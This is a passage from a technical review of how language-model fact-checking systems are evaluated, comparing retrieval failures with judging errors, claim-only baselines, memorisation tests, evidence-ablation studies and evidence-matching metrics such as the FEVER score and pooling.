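The small stores show how a judge performs once it has the evidence, but a working fact-checker has to find the evidence first. When Pavlíček and colleagues switched to the full stores and kept everything else the same, single-pass accuracy fell from 81.0% to 62.0% on FEVER, from 74.2% to 57.0% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65.0% to 36.0% on AVeriTeC. The errors also arose at different stages. For claims with reference evidence, the table gives the first point at which some of that evidence went missing.

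| Where the trail of evidence broke | Errors, small stores | Errors, full stores |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the store | 0 | 37 |
| In the store but not in the candidate pool | 0 | 28 |
| In the pool but not in the packet | 2 | 3 |
| Operational failure | 4 | 2 |
| Nowhere: complete evidence in the packet | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

With a realistic evidence store, the share of errors made on complete evidence fell from 90% to 22%. By this measure, the study that best supports the judging view also supports the retrieval view. The result needs further explanation, however, because Wikipedia and AVeriTeC lost accuracy for different reasons.

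On the two Wikipedia datasets, the system made 27 errors on claims with reference evidence when it used the small stores and 27 when it used the full stores, even though 18 fewer packets contained complete evidence with the full stores. Other passages in the packets may have been sufficient, or the judge may have been able to reach the correct verdicts without them.

Almost all of the Wikipedia loss fell on claims labeled "not enough information", which the table leaves out because they have no reference evidence to trace. The system got 49 of these 65 claims right with the small stores and only 14 with the full ones. The small stores made 39 of the claims easy because they contained nothing on the claim's subject. The judge saw only irrelevant passages and correctly abstained on 38 of them. For the other 26, the store had related passages collected for similar claims, and the system got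 15 wrong. The full Wikipedia has pages on nearly every subject, so the judge often saw passages that were on topic but did not settle the claim. It tended to answer "supported" or "refuted" in these cases, and those verdicts made up 48 of the 51 errors on these claims with the full stores.

These 48 are errors of judgement under the dataset's labels, since no reference evidence was missing. Adding them to the 20 errors on complete evidence gives 68. Evidence was missing from the store, the pool or the packet in another 68, so each account covers 68 of the 142 errors in the full stores. The count is not exact, because some of the 48 verdicts may have been correct. FEVER's annotators missed a good deal of valid evidence, and Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the passages justified the judge's answers.

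In AVeriTeC, complete evidence means something different in each condition. In the small stores, the program looked for the annotators' written answers, and all of them reached the packet for 99 of 100 claims. The full stores contain web pages instead, so the program looked for at least one passage from every page the annotators had cited. The packet included all of these pages for only six claims. The drop from 99 to six therefore does not measure how much harder the search became. With the full stores, a packet can include the wrong paragraph from a cited page and still count as complete, or include the needed fact from another website and count as incomplete.

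The 37 errors listed as "not in the store" are all on AVeriTeC claims with at least one cited page missing from the archive. The system had already failed on 22 of the 60 such claims in the small stores, where it had the annotators' answers, so missing pages can explain at most part of the 37. On the 39 claims whose cited pages were all in the archive, errors doubled from 13 to 26. Accuracy fell by 33 points on these claims and by 25 points on those with a missing page, so gaps in the archive were not the main reason for the decline. Poor retrieval probably contributed, because all the cited pages reached the packet for only six of the 39. The judge also had to read extracts from web pages, which was harder than reading short answers that annotators had written with the claim in mind.

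### What extra searching cost and gained

A second search might find evidence that the first missed. Pavlíček and colleagues tested several ways of letting the language model direct the search. With an adaptive gate, the model reads the packet and either stops or searches for a missing fact, with a limit of three searches. With a question ledger, it writes up to three questions in advance, searches for each and follows up on any that remain unanswered. A tool agent chooses its own actions, including what kind of search to run and which passages to read.

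The table compares these procedures with the single pass on the full stores. The last row comes from a second run of the single pass with the same settings.

| Procedure | Model calls per claim | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive gate | 2.3 to 2.7 | +3.0 | −1.1 | −2.0 |
| Question ledger | 4.6 | +1.0 | 0.0 | +1.0 |
| Tool agent | 7.7 to 10.9 | +4.0 | −5.4 | +6.0 |
| Single pass, repeated | about 1 | +4.0 | −5.4 | +2.0 |

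In the last four columns, running the single pass again changed accuracy on the Wikipedia datasets exactly as much as the agent did, with roughly a tenth of the compute. The judge received the same request for 292 of the 293 claims but changed its verdict on 32, although the researchers had set the model to give its most likely answer each time. The cause is uncertain. In a later run that reduced this variation, the gate gained one to four points and the agent's results ranged from −3.2 to +7.0 points. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the agent was 1.5 points less accurate than the single pass, with a 95% interval from −5.2 to +2.1, and used almost nine model calls per claim.

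A fourth procedure, the dependency controller, lowered accuracy in the small stores by 14 to 23 points and used eight to ten calls per claim. It splits a claim into steps and inserts the answer to one question into the next, which should suit claims that need a chain of facts. Many of the failures occurred because the 9-billion-parameter model did not produce plans and quotations in the required form, so a stronger model might do better.

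More searching did not bring more of the reference evidence to the judge in this experiment, but better retrieval might still help. The single pass had missed complete evidence for 19 Wikipedia claims that had it in the store. The gate and the ledger recovered it for at most three claims per dataset. The agent's final packets held complete evidence for 43 FEVER claims and 42 FEVER 2.0 claims, compared with 54 and 55 for the single pass. The agent sometimes found the evidence during its search but left it out of the packet.

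### Giving the judge the whole document

Another way to test the judge is to remove the search and give it the full source. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks statements about a scientific paper against the paper itself. Most of the statements come from peer reviews of machine-learning papers. The judge reads either ten retrieved passages or the full text, and labels each statement as supported, partially supported, not supported or not determined. If missed passages were the main cause of errors, accuracy should rise with the full text. The table gives accuracy in percent for two judges, with the best retrieval method for each.

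| Statements | o4-mini, ten passages | o4-mini, full text | GPT-5-mini, ten passages | GPT-5-mini, full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from the paper itself | 90.4 | 86.6 | 85.6 | 79.2 |
| From reviews, labelled by reading the paper | 51.4 | 44.2 | 41.7 | 37.9 |
| From reviews, labelled by hand | 25.7 | 26.7 | 29.7 | 31.7 |

The full text raised accuracy by one or two points on the hand-labelled statements and lowered it on the others. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning, not retrieval, limits accuracy on statements from reviews.

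Errors on the 300 hand-labelled statements may come from the labels themselves. The statements belong to a larger set of 800, whose labels depend on how the paper's authors replied to the reviewer, not on what the paper contains. An author may concede a point out of politeness or promise to fix it later. When the researchers also labelled all 800 statements by reading the papers, the two sets of labels matched for only 21.9% of them, while random labels in the same proportions would match for about 20%. The hand labels include far more "partially supported" statements than the labels based on the papers, so they seem to follow the authors' replies too, and a judge that read the paper perfectly could still score badly against them.

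The statements labelled by reading the paper are a fairer test. On these, all five judges in the study did worse with the full text than with the best set of retrieved passages. But 359 of the 800 correct answers in this set are "not determined". A judge that sees only ten passages may choose that label more often simply because it has less evidence, and so score well without reading any better.

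Retrieval mattered for the statements taken from the papers themselves, all of which are true. The researchers read 150 errors on these statements, 30 from each judge. In 55.3% of them, the judge had the right passage but withheld full support because the passage did not repeat some detail, such as an exact count, word for word. In 36.0%, the search had missed the right passage. The remaining 8.7% were replies that the program could not interpret.

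Those shares don't show how much judges differ. When o4-mini received only the paragraph that a statement came from, its accuracy rose from 90.4% to 98.8%, eliminating seven eighths of its errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 84.4% to 86.0%, and the small model Qwen2.5-7B got worse. The statements and the search were the same for each judge, so how much better evidence would help depends heavily on the judge.

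### Where the evidence sits in the packet

For the statements taken from the papers, o4-mini did better with ten passages than with the full text, even though the full text always contained the evidence. One explanation is that evidence is harder for a judge to use when a lot of other text surrounds it. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* tested this. The researchers placed reference evidence at 11 positions, from beginning to end, in texts of about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. The rest of the text came from Wikipedia's article on llamas. They tested five open-weight models on claims from HoVer, ClimateFEVER and FEVEROUS, a dataset of Wikipedia claims.

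Accuracy was generally higher when the evidence came at the beginning or end of the text than in the middle, and it tended to fall as the text got longer. On FEVEROUS, Qwen2.5-7B was right on 62% of claims with no evidence and 82% with the evidence alone. With the evidence halfway through a 16,000-token text, it was right on only 52%, which is worse than with no evidence and close to guessing between two labels. Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model, was much steadier. It was right on 82% with the evidence alone and between 76% and 83% with the evidence in the middle, depending on the length of the text.

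Work on question answering suggests that shortening the evidence packet helps only if the necessary evidence stays in it. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, found that on artificial tasks, models made less use of the same evidence in a long text than in a short extract. On more realistic questions that required several facts, the models did better with the full text than with retrieved passages, because the retrieved set often left something out.

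An article about llamas is also easy to tell apart from evidence about a claim, whereas real searches return passages that look relevant. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) compared the two situations in question answering. With one relevant passage among four weakly related ones, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy varied between 79.0% and 82.7% depending on the position of the relevant passage. Adding one highly misleading passage lowered accuracy by about six points. With real search results, no method of ordering the passages was significantly better than shuffling them. Good retrievers rank misleading passages highly along with relevant ones, so moving the top results to a favourable position promotes both.

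Position is therefore unlikely to explain many of the errors that Pavlíček and colleagues found in packets of eight passages or fewer. Their AVeriTeC results allow a small test of its effect. Adding a reranker to embedding search left the same passages in the packet for 99 of 100 claims but changed their order for 31, and accuracy was 65% with the reranker and 61% without it. Some of that difference may be due to chance, since repeating the single pass on identical packets from the small stores changed the verdict on 20 of the 293 claims.

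## The case that models decide from memory and wording

A judge that answers "refuted" on the bridge claim after reading only about paint and tolls must be relying on memory, the claim's wording or luck. If judges often work this way, a correct verdict reveals little about the evidence.

To test whether models decide from memory and wording, researchers use a claim-only condition, in which the judge sees the claim but no evidence. The Dunmere Bridge is invented, so a model can't have memorized when it opened. If a judge succeeds on many claims like this without evidence, it must be relying on their wording. With claims about real events, memory can also help.

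### Clues in the wording

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained the language model BERT on FEVER claims without any evidence. It labelled 61.7% of claims correctly, compared with 33.3% for giving every claim the same label. A leading system that did read evidence scored only eight points higher than the claim-only model.

Much of this success came from the annotators' habit of negating true sentences to make false claims. As a result, 83% of the uses of "did not" and 90% of the uses of "yet to" in the training data were in refuted claims. Schuster and colleagues also trained a simpler classifier twice to see how much general knowledge contributed. It scored 57.3% starting with word representations learned from other text and 54.1% starting with random ones, so knowledge from outside FEVER added little.

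They then built a test set in which the claim's wording gives no clue to the label. One original pair has the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor and a sentence that supports it. They added the claim that he is an American actor and an invented sentence to support that. Each claim now matches one sentence and contradicts the other. Three classifiers that had scored 81% to 86% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims scored 56% to 59% on the new pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Memory may account for part of the drop, since the invented sentences contradict real facts.

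A classifier that can do well without evidence may still use evidence when it has some. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), a successor to BERT reached 61.5% on FEVER from the claims alone and 88.9% with evidence.

Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, found a different shortcut, which is to predict the verdict from the evidence alone. They took claims from the fact-checking websites PolitiFact and Snopes and used the top ten Google snippets for each claim as evidence. On PolitiFact, BERT's macro-F1 was 0.28 with the claim alone, 0.29 with the claim and the snippets, and 0.36 with the snippets alone. The snippets-only classifier never saw the claim, so it could not have been checking the claim against the evidence. Hansen and colleagues infer that search results for true claims differ from those for false ones. A classifier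 that relied on this difference could not tell "the earth is round" from "the earth is flat" if both claims returned the same results.

### Claim-only scores in 2026

Usmanova and colleagues ran claim-only tests on the four datasets from their substitution study. Their simplest classifier, a logistic regression, learns from labelled claims how strongly each word predicts each label. They also tested the two Llama models with and without BM25 evidence, using the same prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent.

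| Dataset | Word-based classifier, claim only | Llama 8B, claim only | Llama 8B, with evidence | Llama 70B, claim only | Llama 70B, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 55.2 | 31.0 | 52.6 | 64.0 | 70.8 |
| SciFact | 42.7 | 46.0 | 46.3 | 47.0 | 47.3 |
| ClimateCheck | 60.2 | 52.6 | 28.2 | 53.9 | 34.5 |
| ClimateFEVER | 39.6 | 39.0 | 42.9 | 24.0 | 44.2 |

Retrieved evidence helped both models on AVeriTeC and made almost no difference on SciFact. On ClimateCheck, it lowered accuracy by 24.4 points for the smaller model and 19.4 for the larger. The word-based classifier, which reads no evidence, beat SANCTUARY (37.0%) and AIC CTU (39.7%) on ClimateCheck.

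The larger model's 20-point gain on ClimateFEVER reflects its poor starting score more than the evidence. Without evidence, it answered "refuted" for more than 85% of the claims, although fewer than 20% had that label. A model can learn a general tendency to reject climate claims from its training, as well as knowledge of the facts.

The study reports 3,199 ClimateCheck claims, but the 2025 edition it cites has only 435, so each item is probably one claim paired with one abstract. The same claim could then appear in both the training and the test data, which would help the word-based classifier but not Llama, which was not trained on the dataset. Each label also describes how one particular abstract bears on the claim. If the search returns a different, irrelevant abstract, a judge that answers "not enough information" is marked wrong even though that answer is correct for the abstract it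 read.

Results on biomedical claims are more mixed. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, nine small classifiers averaged a macro-F1 of 0.547 on claims alone, 0.386 with abstracts retrieved from the PubMed database and 0.692 with reference evidence. Three language models that gave only a label averaged 0.331, 0.343 and 0.648 in the same conditions. Poor retrieved abstracts hurt the classifiers but not the language models, which scored low on these claims until they had the reference evidence.

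### The Claude Opus 4.8 experiment

A stronger judge than Llama might handle poor passages better, so Usmanova and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 AVeriTeC claims and 55 ClimateCheck claims. They kept the prompt the same and gave the model no evidence, three passages retrieved with TF-IDF, or the reference evidence. In a further test, the model could request a second search, which returned eight passages. It requested one for 16 of the AVeriTeC claims and 17 of the ClimateCheck claims.

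| Evidence | AVeriTeC, correct of 63 | ClimateCheck, correct of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 (81.0%) | 38 (69.1%) |
| One search | 24 (38.1%) | 33 (60.0%) |
| Second search on request | 30 (47.6%) | 31 (56.4%) |
| Reference evidence | 55 (87.3%) | 39 (70.9%) |

On AVeriTeC, the model scored 49 points higher with reference evidence than with a single search. Usmanova and colleagues argue that retrieval is the bottleneck, because the same model was used throughout and so its reasoning ability cannot explain the gap.

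The retrieved passages cause most of the 49-point gap, which amounts to 31 claims. Removing the passages and giving the judge only the claim recovers 27 of the 31, and reference evidence recovers only four more. If missing evidence were the main problem, a judge with no evidence should do no better than a judge with three poor passages. Better retrieval would reduce the harm, but so would a filter that discards irrelevant passages or a judge that ignores them. The second search recovered six claims on AVeriTeC but still left the model with 21 fewer correct verdicts than it had with no search.

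Passages can mislead the judge. In one test from their comparison of larger judges and multi-role procedures, Pavlíček and colleagues withheld the annotated evidence and supplied only passages written for other claims. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and one passage said that a statement had come from a prank website called React 365. The multi-role procedure labelled the claim "refuted" on the grounds that it was a prank, although the passage and the claim had only the number in common.

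Irrelevant passages can also make a judge abstain. The Llama prompts that Usmanova and colleagues printed define "not enough information" as evidence that is insufficient to decide, so a judge that follows them should abstain when its three passages are off topic. In the test by Pavlíček and colleagues, the 9-billion-parameter judge gave a decisive verdict on only 43 of 300 claims, and the 27-billion-parameter judge on 21. If Claude Opus 4.8 did the same, many of its lost verdicts were reasonable abstentions on irrelevant passages. Usmanova and colleagues do not report which verdicts it gave, so this is a guess.

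Llama's results make the guess more plausible. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 70.8% on AVeriTeC with BM25 passages, while Claude Opus 4.8, a newer and stronger model, scored 38.1% with TF-IDF passages. The samples differ, but the two search methods recovered nearly the same share of the reference evidence on this dataset. Poor passages alone therefore cannot explain the low score, and how a judge responds to them must matter too. Llama may have kept answering from memory where Claude Opus 4.8 relied on the passages.

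A different prompt could change any of these figures. Telling the model to use background knowledge when the passages are irrelevant might raise its score with retrieved evidence, and telling it to rely only on the passages might reduce its claim-only score to almost nothing. The researchers used one prompt per dataset for their language models and did not test other wordings.

The samples are also small. The drop of 27 claims is much too large to be chance, but the gain of four from reference evidence could be. Even if that evidence corrected four verdicts and made none wrong, chance would produce a result that lopsided about one time in eight. On ClimateCheck the gain was one claim, or 1.8 points, and Usmanova and colleagues themselves treat differences below about five points as possible label noise.

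### Whether the model had seen the answers

The model may have reached 81% accuracy without evidence because it had read about the claims in training. AVeriTeC's claims come from published fact-checks, and the dataset has been public since 2023, so a model trained later could have read the fact-checks, the labels or ordinary news coverage of the same events. In that case, its high accuracy would not show that evidence is unnecessary in general.

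Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested this kind of memory by having Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model, label 2,554 AVeriTeC claims true or false without evidence. They then repeated the test with names, places and dates replaced by placeholders. Without these details, the model labelled almost every claim false. The share of true claims it labelled correctly fell from 42.1% to 13.1%, while the share of false claims it labelled correctly rose from 84.6% to 93.7%. Because most claims in the dataset are false, overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 71.0% to 67.8%.

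Hiding names also removes information. "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19" became an uncheckable claim that an unnamed country had developed a vaccine to fight an unnamed person, because the software misclassified the disease as a person. Lu and Setiawan therefore ran the same test on GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in 2017, before 97.5% of the claims. It correctly identified 39.4% of true claims with the names visible and 68.6% with them hidden, so hiding names does not by itself push a model towards "false". But GPT-2-XL is a weak control, because its accuracy with the names visible was 60.6%, below the 67.9% from always answering "false", and because it differs from Qwen3-14B in ability as well as in training date. The experiment supports the view that Qwen3-14B used knowledge of the people and events named, but it cannot show whether that knowledge came from fact-checks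 or from the news.

Evidence still helped this model. On 2,513 claims labeled true or false, it scored 75.3% with no evidence and 84.4% with up to five of the dataset's own evidence passages, which removed more than a third of its errors. Claude Opus 4.8 had only 12 errors to correct on its 63 claims, and reference evidence removed a net four, a similar proportion. When a model already answers most claims correctly from memory, even perfect evidence can raise its score by only a few points.

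### Removing the evidence that the judge cites

A claim-only test shows what a judge can do without evidence, but not whether it relies on the evidence it has. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) test this in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. The judge reads a claim with numbered sentences, gives a verdict and lists the sentences it used. A program deletes those sentences and prompts the judge again, for four more rounds. With the bridge claim, a judge that cites passages A and B should switch to "not enough information" once both are deleted.

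The researchers test only claims labelled supported or refuted, and they keep counting the original label as correct. Falling accuracy is therefore the desired result. If *a*₀ is the accuracy before any deletion and *a*ᵣ the accuracy after round *r*, their three measures are:

- Immediate sensitivity, 1 − *a*₁/*a*₀, is the share of the original accuracy that disappears after the first deletion.
- End-state retention, 1 − *a*₄/*a*₀, is the share that has disappeared after the fourth. Despite the name, a high value means that the judge has retained little.
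- Ideal offset, 1 − (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + *a*₄)/4, covers all four rounds and is also higher for judges that stop giving the original verdict sooner.

On FEVER, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had an initial accuracy of 83.1% and an immediate sensitivity of 43.8%, so it still labelled 46.7% of claims correctly after the sentences it had cited were deleted. The table gives each judge's accuracy before and after deletion, in percent. The accuracies after deletion were calculated from the published measures.

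| Judge on FEVER | All sentences | After one deletion | After four deletions | Ideal offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 | 39.3 | 19.0 | 71.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 20.1 | 1.3 | 90.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.2 | 27.5 | 3.8 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, standard fine-tuning | 96.2 | 85.8 | 85.6 | 14.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to abstain | 95.7 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 99.7 |

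Deng and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf language models rely more on memory than on the evidence. In one example, Llama first supports the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, citing a sentence that states this. After that sentence is deleted, Llama gives the same verdict but cites another sentence that does not establish the claim.

The numbers support a weaker conclusion. Every off-the-shelf judge lost at least 44% of its accuracy after the first deletion, and two of the four had almost none left after the fourth. The judges rarely swapped "supported" for "refuted" or the reverse, so most of the lost verdicts became "not enough information", as they should. Some of the verdicts that stayed the same may have been justified, because a Wikipedia page can state the same fact twice and the judge may have cited only one of the sentences. A judge that cites the wrong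 sentence also keeps its real evidence after the first deletion, so it appears to ignore evidence. Results on SciFact fit this explanation, since Llama still labeled 43% of claims correctly after one deletion but only about 6% after four.

The two fine-tuned versions of Llama are the best argument for the test, because verdict accuracy alone could not distinguish them. Their accuracy with all sentences differs by half a point, but when the evidence is removed, the version with standard fine-tuning keeps nearly all its verdicts and the other drops them at once. This difference comes partly from their training. Standard fine-tuning used only supported and refuted claims with their evidence, so it included no examples in which the model should abstain. The other version trained on the same claims with and without their evidence, and learned to answer "not enough information" when the evidence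 was missing. It did the same on three datasets outside its training data, losing between 92% and 96% of its accuracy after the first deletion.

Judges may also combine evidence with memory. *InteGround* (2025) found that language models tended to accept a conclusion when part of the necessary evidence was missing, apparently because they filled the gap from memory. For example, if a claim depended on the dates of a bridge and a tunnel, a judge might read the bridge's date in the evidence and remember the tunnel's. Adding predictions from a stricter classifier made the models better at spotting incomplete evidence but worse at recognising complete evidence.

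### What memory cannot provide

A fact-checker that relies on memory will struggle with recent events. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested models on facts that had changed after their training ended, in areas such as sport, finance and drug approvals. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly (23.3%). In an older example from Schuster and colleagues, the claim that Simona Halep "failed to ever win a Wimbledon title" was true until she won one in July 2019. Without a current source, a model trained before then would still judge the claim true.

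Some recently published claims can be checked with old evidence. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined fact-checks published after models' training had ended and found that some concerned historical events or established policies, while others combined several older facts in a new way. Models could check both kinds from memory, so a test of new claims has to establish when the relevant facts arose, not just when the fact-check was published.

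*When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* points out that a correct label is difficult to audit without evidence, and this applies even when a model answers correctly from memory. Pavlíček and colleagues cite research in which professional fact-checkers asked for automated explanations that they could replicate and that identified the evidence behind a verdict and anything uncertain or missing. An explanation that does not reflect the evidence can be worse than none. In another study they cite, readers who saw a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than readers who saw nothing, and showing the retrieved passages was safer.

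## Scoring evidence by matching annotated passages

Users who want to audit a verdict need good evidence, so researchers have to score the evidence as well as the verdict. The oldest method compares the passages a system returns with the passages annotators marked. The annotation is expensive, but a short program can then score any number of systems at almost no cost, and two laboratories will get the same result from the same output. The retrieval score also doesn't depend on the judge, because the judge's memory doesn't affect which passages a search for the claim returns.

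### Complete sets and partial matches

Annotators often find more than one way to settle a claim. For the claim that the Dunmere Bridge opened before the Callow Tunnel, suppose they recorded two evidence sets, each sufficient by itself:

- Set 1 is passages A and B, which give the bridge's date (1934) and the tunnel's (1929).
- Set 2 is "Mayor Ode opened the Dunmere Bridge" (F), "Ode succeeded Finch as mayor" (G) and "Mayor Finch opened the Callow Tunnel" (H).

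One system returns A, F, G, C and D, in that order. These include three of the five marked passages, but none of those three concerns the tunnel. Another system returns D, A, C, B and E. Only two of these are marked, but they make up set 1 and settle the claim.

| Measure | What it counts | A, F, G, C, D | D, A, C, B, E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of returned passages that are marked | 3/5 | 2/5 |
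| Recall | Share of marked passages that the system returned | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 divided by the rank of the first marked passage | 1 | 1/2 |
| nDCG@5 | Marked passages, weighted by rank | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Complete-set recovery | 1 if at least one whole set is present, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the reciprocal rank averaged over many claims. In normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a marked passage at rank *i* adds 1/log₂(*i* + 1), so first place is worth 1, second place 0.63 and third place 0.5. The first list scores 2.13. An ideal list, with marked passages in all five places, would score 2.95, so the first list's nDCG is 2.13/2.95, or 0.72.

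The first five measures all give a higher score to the list that cannot settle the claim, and only complete-set recovery ranks the other list higher. Pavlíček and colleagues define complete-set recovery as 1 if *A* ⊆ *P* for at least one recorded set *A*, where *P* is the group of marked passages present at a given stage. Rank measures are still useful for comparing search methods before anyone has fixed the packet size. If a new method moves passage B from rank 40 to rank 8, a packet of five stays the same, but nDCG over the first 100 results goes up.

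The difference between complete and partial matches matters only when a claim needs several passages. In FEVER, 16.82% of claims need more than one sentence. In SciFact, about 94% of the rationales are a single sentence.

### The FEVER and SciFact scores

The FEVER score is the share of claims for which a system gives the right label and its evidence includes at least one complete annotated set. The system may submit at most five sentences per claim (*Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks*, 2018). Claims labelled "not enough information" need only the right label, so a system that gives this answer every time scores 33.33% on the balanced test set.

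The scoring program from the 2018 FEVER competition also reports evidence precision, recall and F1. Recall counts only complete evidence sets, so it would be 0 for the first list above and 1 for the second. The table gives the results that Thorne and colleagues reported for the top four teams, in percent.

| Team | Evidence precision | Evidence recall | Evidence F1 | Label accuracy | FEVER score |
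|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNC-NLP | 42.27 | 70.91 | 52.96 | 68.21 | 64.21 |
| UCL Machine Reading Group | 22.16 | 82.84 | 34.97 | 67.62 | 62.52 |
| Athene | 23.61 | 85.19 | 36.97 | 65.46 | 61.58 |
| Papelo | 92.18 | 50.02 | 64.85 | 61.08 | 57.36 |

Papelo had the highest evidence F1 but came fourth because it submitted a complete set of evidence for only half of the claims that needed one. The team with the highest evidence recall, 86.07%, came 18th, with a label accuracy of 33.33%, the same as guessing. A system can therefore have high evidence recall and poor label accuracy, and a single combined score does not show which of the two is weak.

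Other scores are more lenient. Deng and colleagues use strict accuracy, which requires the right label and at least one marked sentence. With the right label, the list A, F, G, C, D would pass this test but fail FEVER's.

SciFact scores systems at two levels. At the abstract level, a system earns credit for returning an abstract that annotators marked as evidence and giving it the right label. A stricter version also requires the system to pick out a complete rationale using no more than three sentences. At the sentence level, a sentence counts only if the system also returned the rest of the rationale it belongs to. Wadden and colleagues set no limit on the number of sentences here because every unnecessary one lowers precision. *Overview and Insights from the SciVer Shared Task on Scientific Claim Verification* (2021) reports that the two levels ranked systems similarly in a later competition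 on this dataset.

### Scoring the search and the selection separately

A low recovery rate in the packet can come from a poor search or from poor selection. To tell these apart, researchers measure recovery in both the candidate pool and the packet. The share of sets recovered in the pool that selection drops is 1 − (packet recovery ÷ pool recovery).

Suppose two systems each deliver a complete set to the judge for 60 of 100 claims. In the first system, the pool held a complete set for 90 claims, so selection dropped a third of what the search had found, and the system needs a better reranker or a larger packet. In the second, the pool held a complete set for only 62 claims, so the system needs a better search, because a perfect reranker would add at most two claims. In the small stores that Pavlíček and colleagues used, the search missed no complete set and selection dropped only two, so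 neither stage had much room to improve.

Measuring only the pool can give a false impression of progress, because pool recovery cannot fall as searches continue, but packet recovery can. The system Pavlíček and colleagues tested reselects the packet each time a search adds candidates, so a new passage can displace one that the judge needs.

### How large a packet to allow

Adding passages to the packet recovers more of the annotated evidence but also gives the judge more irrelevant text. *GEAR* (2019) measured both effects, as percentages, on the FEVER dataset, using a system that discards sentences below a chosen relevance threshold.

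| Threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (keep everything) | 24.08 | 86.72 | 37.69 | 74.84 |
| 0.001 | 40.60 | 86.36 | 55.23 | 74.91 |
| 0.1 | 70.61 | 81.64 | 75.72 | 74.81 |

Evidence F1 doubled while label accuracy barely changed. Irrelevant sentences apparently had little effect on this judge's accuracy. The five-point fall in recall also had little effect, perhaps because removing distracting sentences made up for it. Other judges are more sensitive to distraction, as Cuconasu and colleagues found when they added a single misleading passage. The best packet size therefore depends on the judge and cannot be determined from evidence F1.

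*Team Papelo* (2019) describes how the team stopped limiting the judge to five sentences and let it read up to the first 50 sentences of each retrieved article. Label accuracy on the test set rose from 57.54% to 61.08%, and the FEVER score rose from 55.39% to 57.36%, but evidence recall fell from 62.45% to 50.02%. The system could no longer submit everything the judge had read, and the scoring program counted only what was submitted. Evidence recall in the FEVER competition thus measures the evidence a system cites, which may differ from the text its judge reads.

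*FEVEROUS* (2021) introduced a dataset with evidence from both sentences and tables. Its score caps the evidence at five sentences and 25 table cells instead of measuring precision, because annotators are unlikely to have marked every valid passage, and a precision score would penalise systems for finding valid passages they missed.

### Valid passages that nobody marked

The same problem is the main objection to matching annotated passages. A system that returns only the unmarked sentence "The Callow Tunnel was five years old when the Dunmere Bridge opened" scores zero on every measure in the first table. Deng and colleagues point out that the creators of datasets such as FEVER usually asked annotators for enough evidence to settle a claim, not for all of it.

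After the FEVER competition, volunteers checked evidence that the systems had returned for 618 claims. They found 308 new evidence sets for claims already labelled supported or refuted, and 280 of these were single sentences. They also found evidence that settled 87 claims labelled "not enough information". A system that had found this evidence and given the correct verdict had received no credit for either. The sample favoured claims that many systems had got wrong, so evidence is probably missing less often in the whole dataset than these figures suggest.

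Incomplete annotations also affect systems trained on them. Deng and colleagues used three language models to search the training data for more evidence and added the sentences that a majority chose. On ClimateFEVER, a judge trained with the additions cited 62.56% of the marked evidence, compared with 29.49% for one trained without them, and its precision was slightly higher. On FEVER, training with the additions lowered precision from 77.90% to 71.64%. Some of the extra citations may have been valid sentences that the annotators had not marked, but the scores do not distinguish these from mistakes.

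### Pooling

Annotators cannot read half a million abstracts for every claim, so the usual solution is pooling, which the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of search competitions, made popular. Organisers run several search systems and merge the top results from each into one list. Annotators judge only the abstracts on that list, and the scoring program treats all others as irrelevant.

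*SciFact-Open* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2022) used pooling to test 279 SciFact claims on a collection of 500,000 abstracts. Four fact-checking systems each contributed the 250 claim-abstract pairs it rated most likely to contain evidence. Annotators judged the 732 pairs that remained after duplicates were removed and found evidence in 251. Added to the 209 such pairs in the original dataset for these claims, these more than doubled the total, although the collection was also about 100 times as large.

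Lower-ranked results from each system yielded less evidence. The top 50 pairs from each system yielded 83 pieces, and the last 50 yielded only 24. Adding different systems mattered more, since 154 of the 251 pieces were each found by only one system.

This favors systems that help build the pool. Wadden and colleagues rescored each of the four as if its results had not been included, and three of them lost about 15% of their F1 score. ParagraphJoint, for example, fell from 50.3 to 42.3. A fifth system, ARSJoint, became available too late to contribute to the pool and scored 41.4. That is less than one point below ParagraphJoint's reduced score, but about nine points below its original score. Wadden and colleagues recommend comparing new systems with the reduced scores.

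### Binary preference

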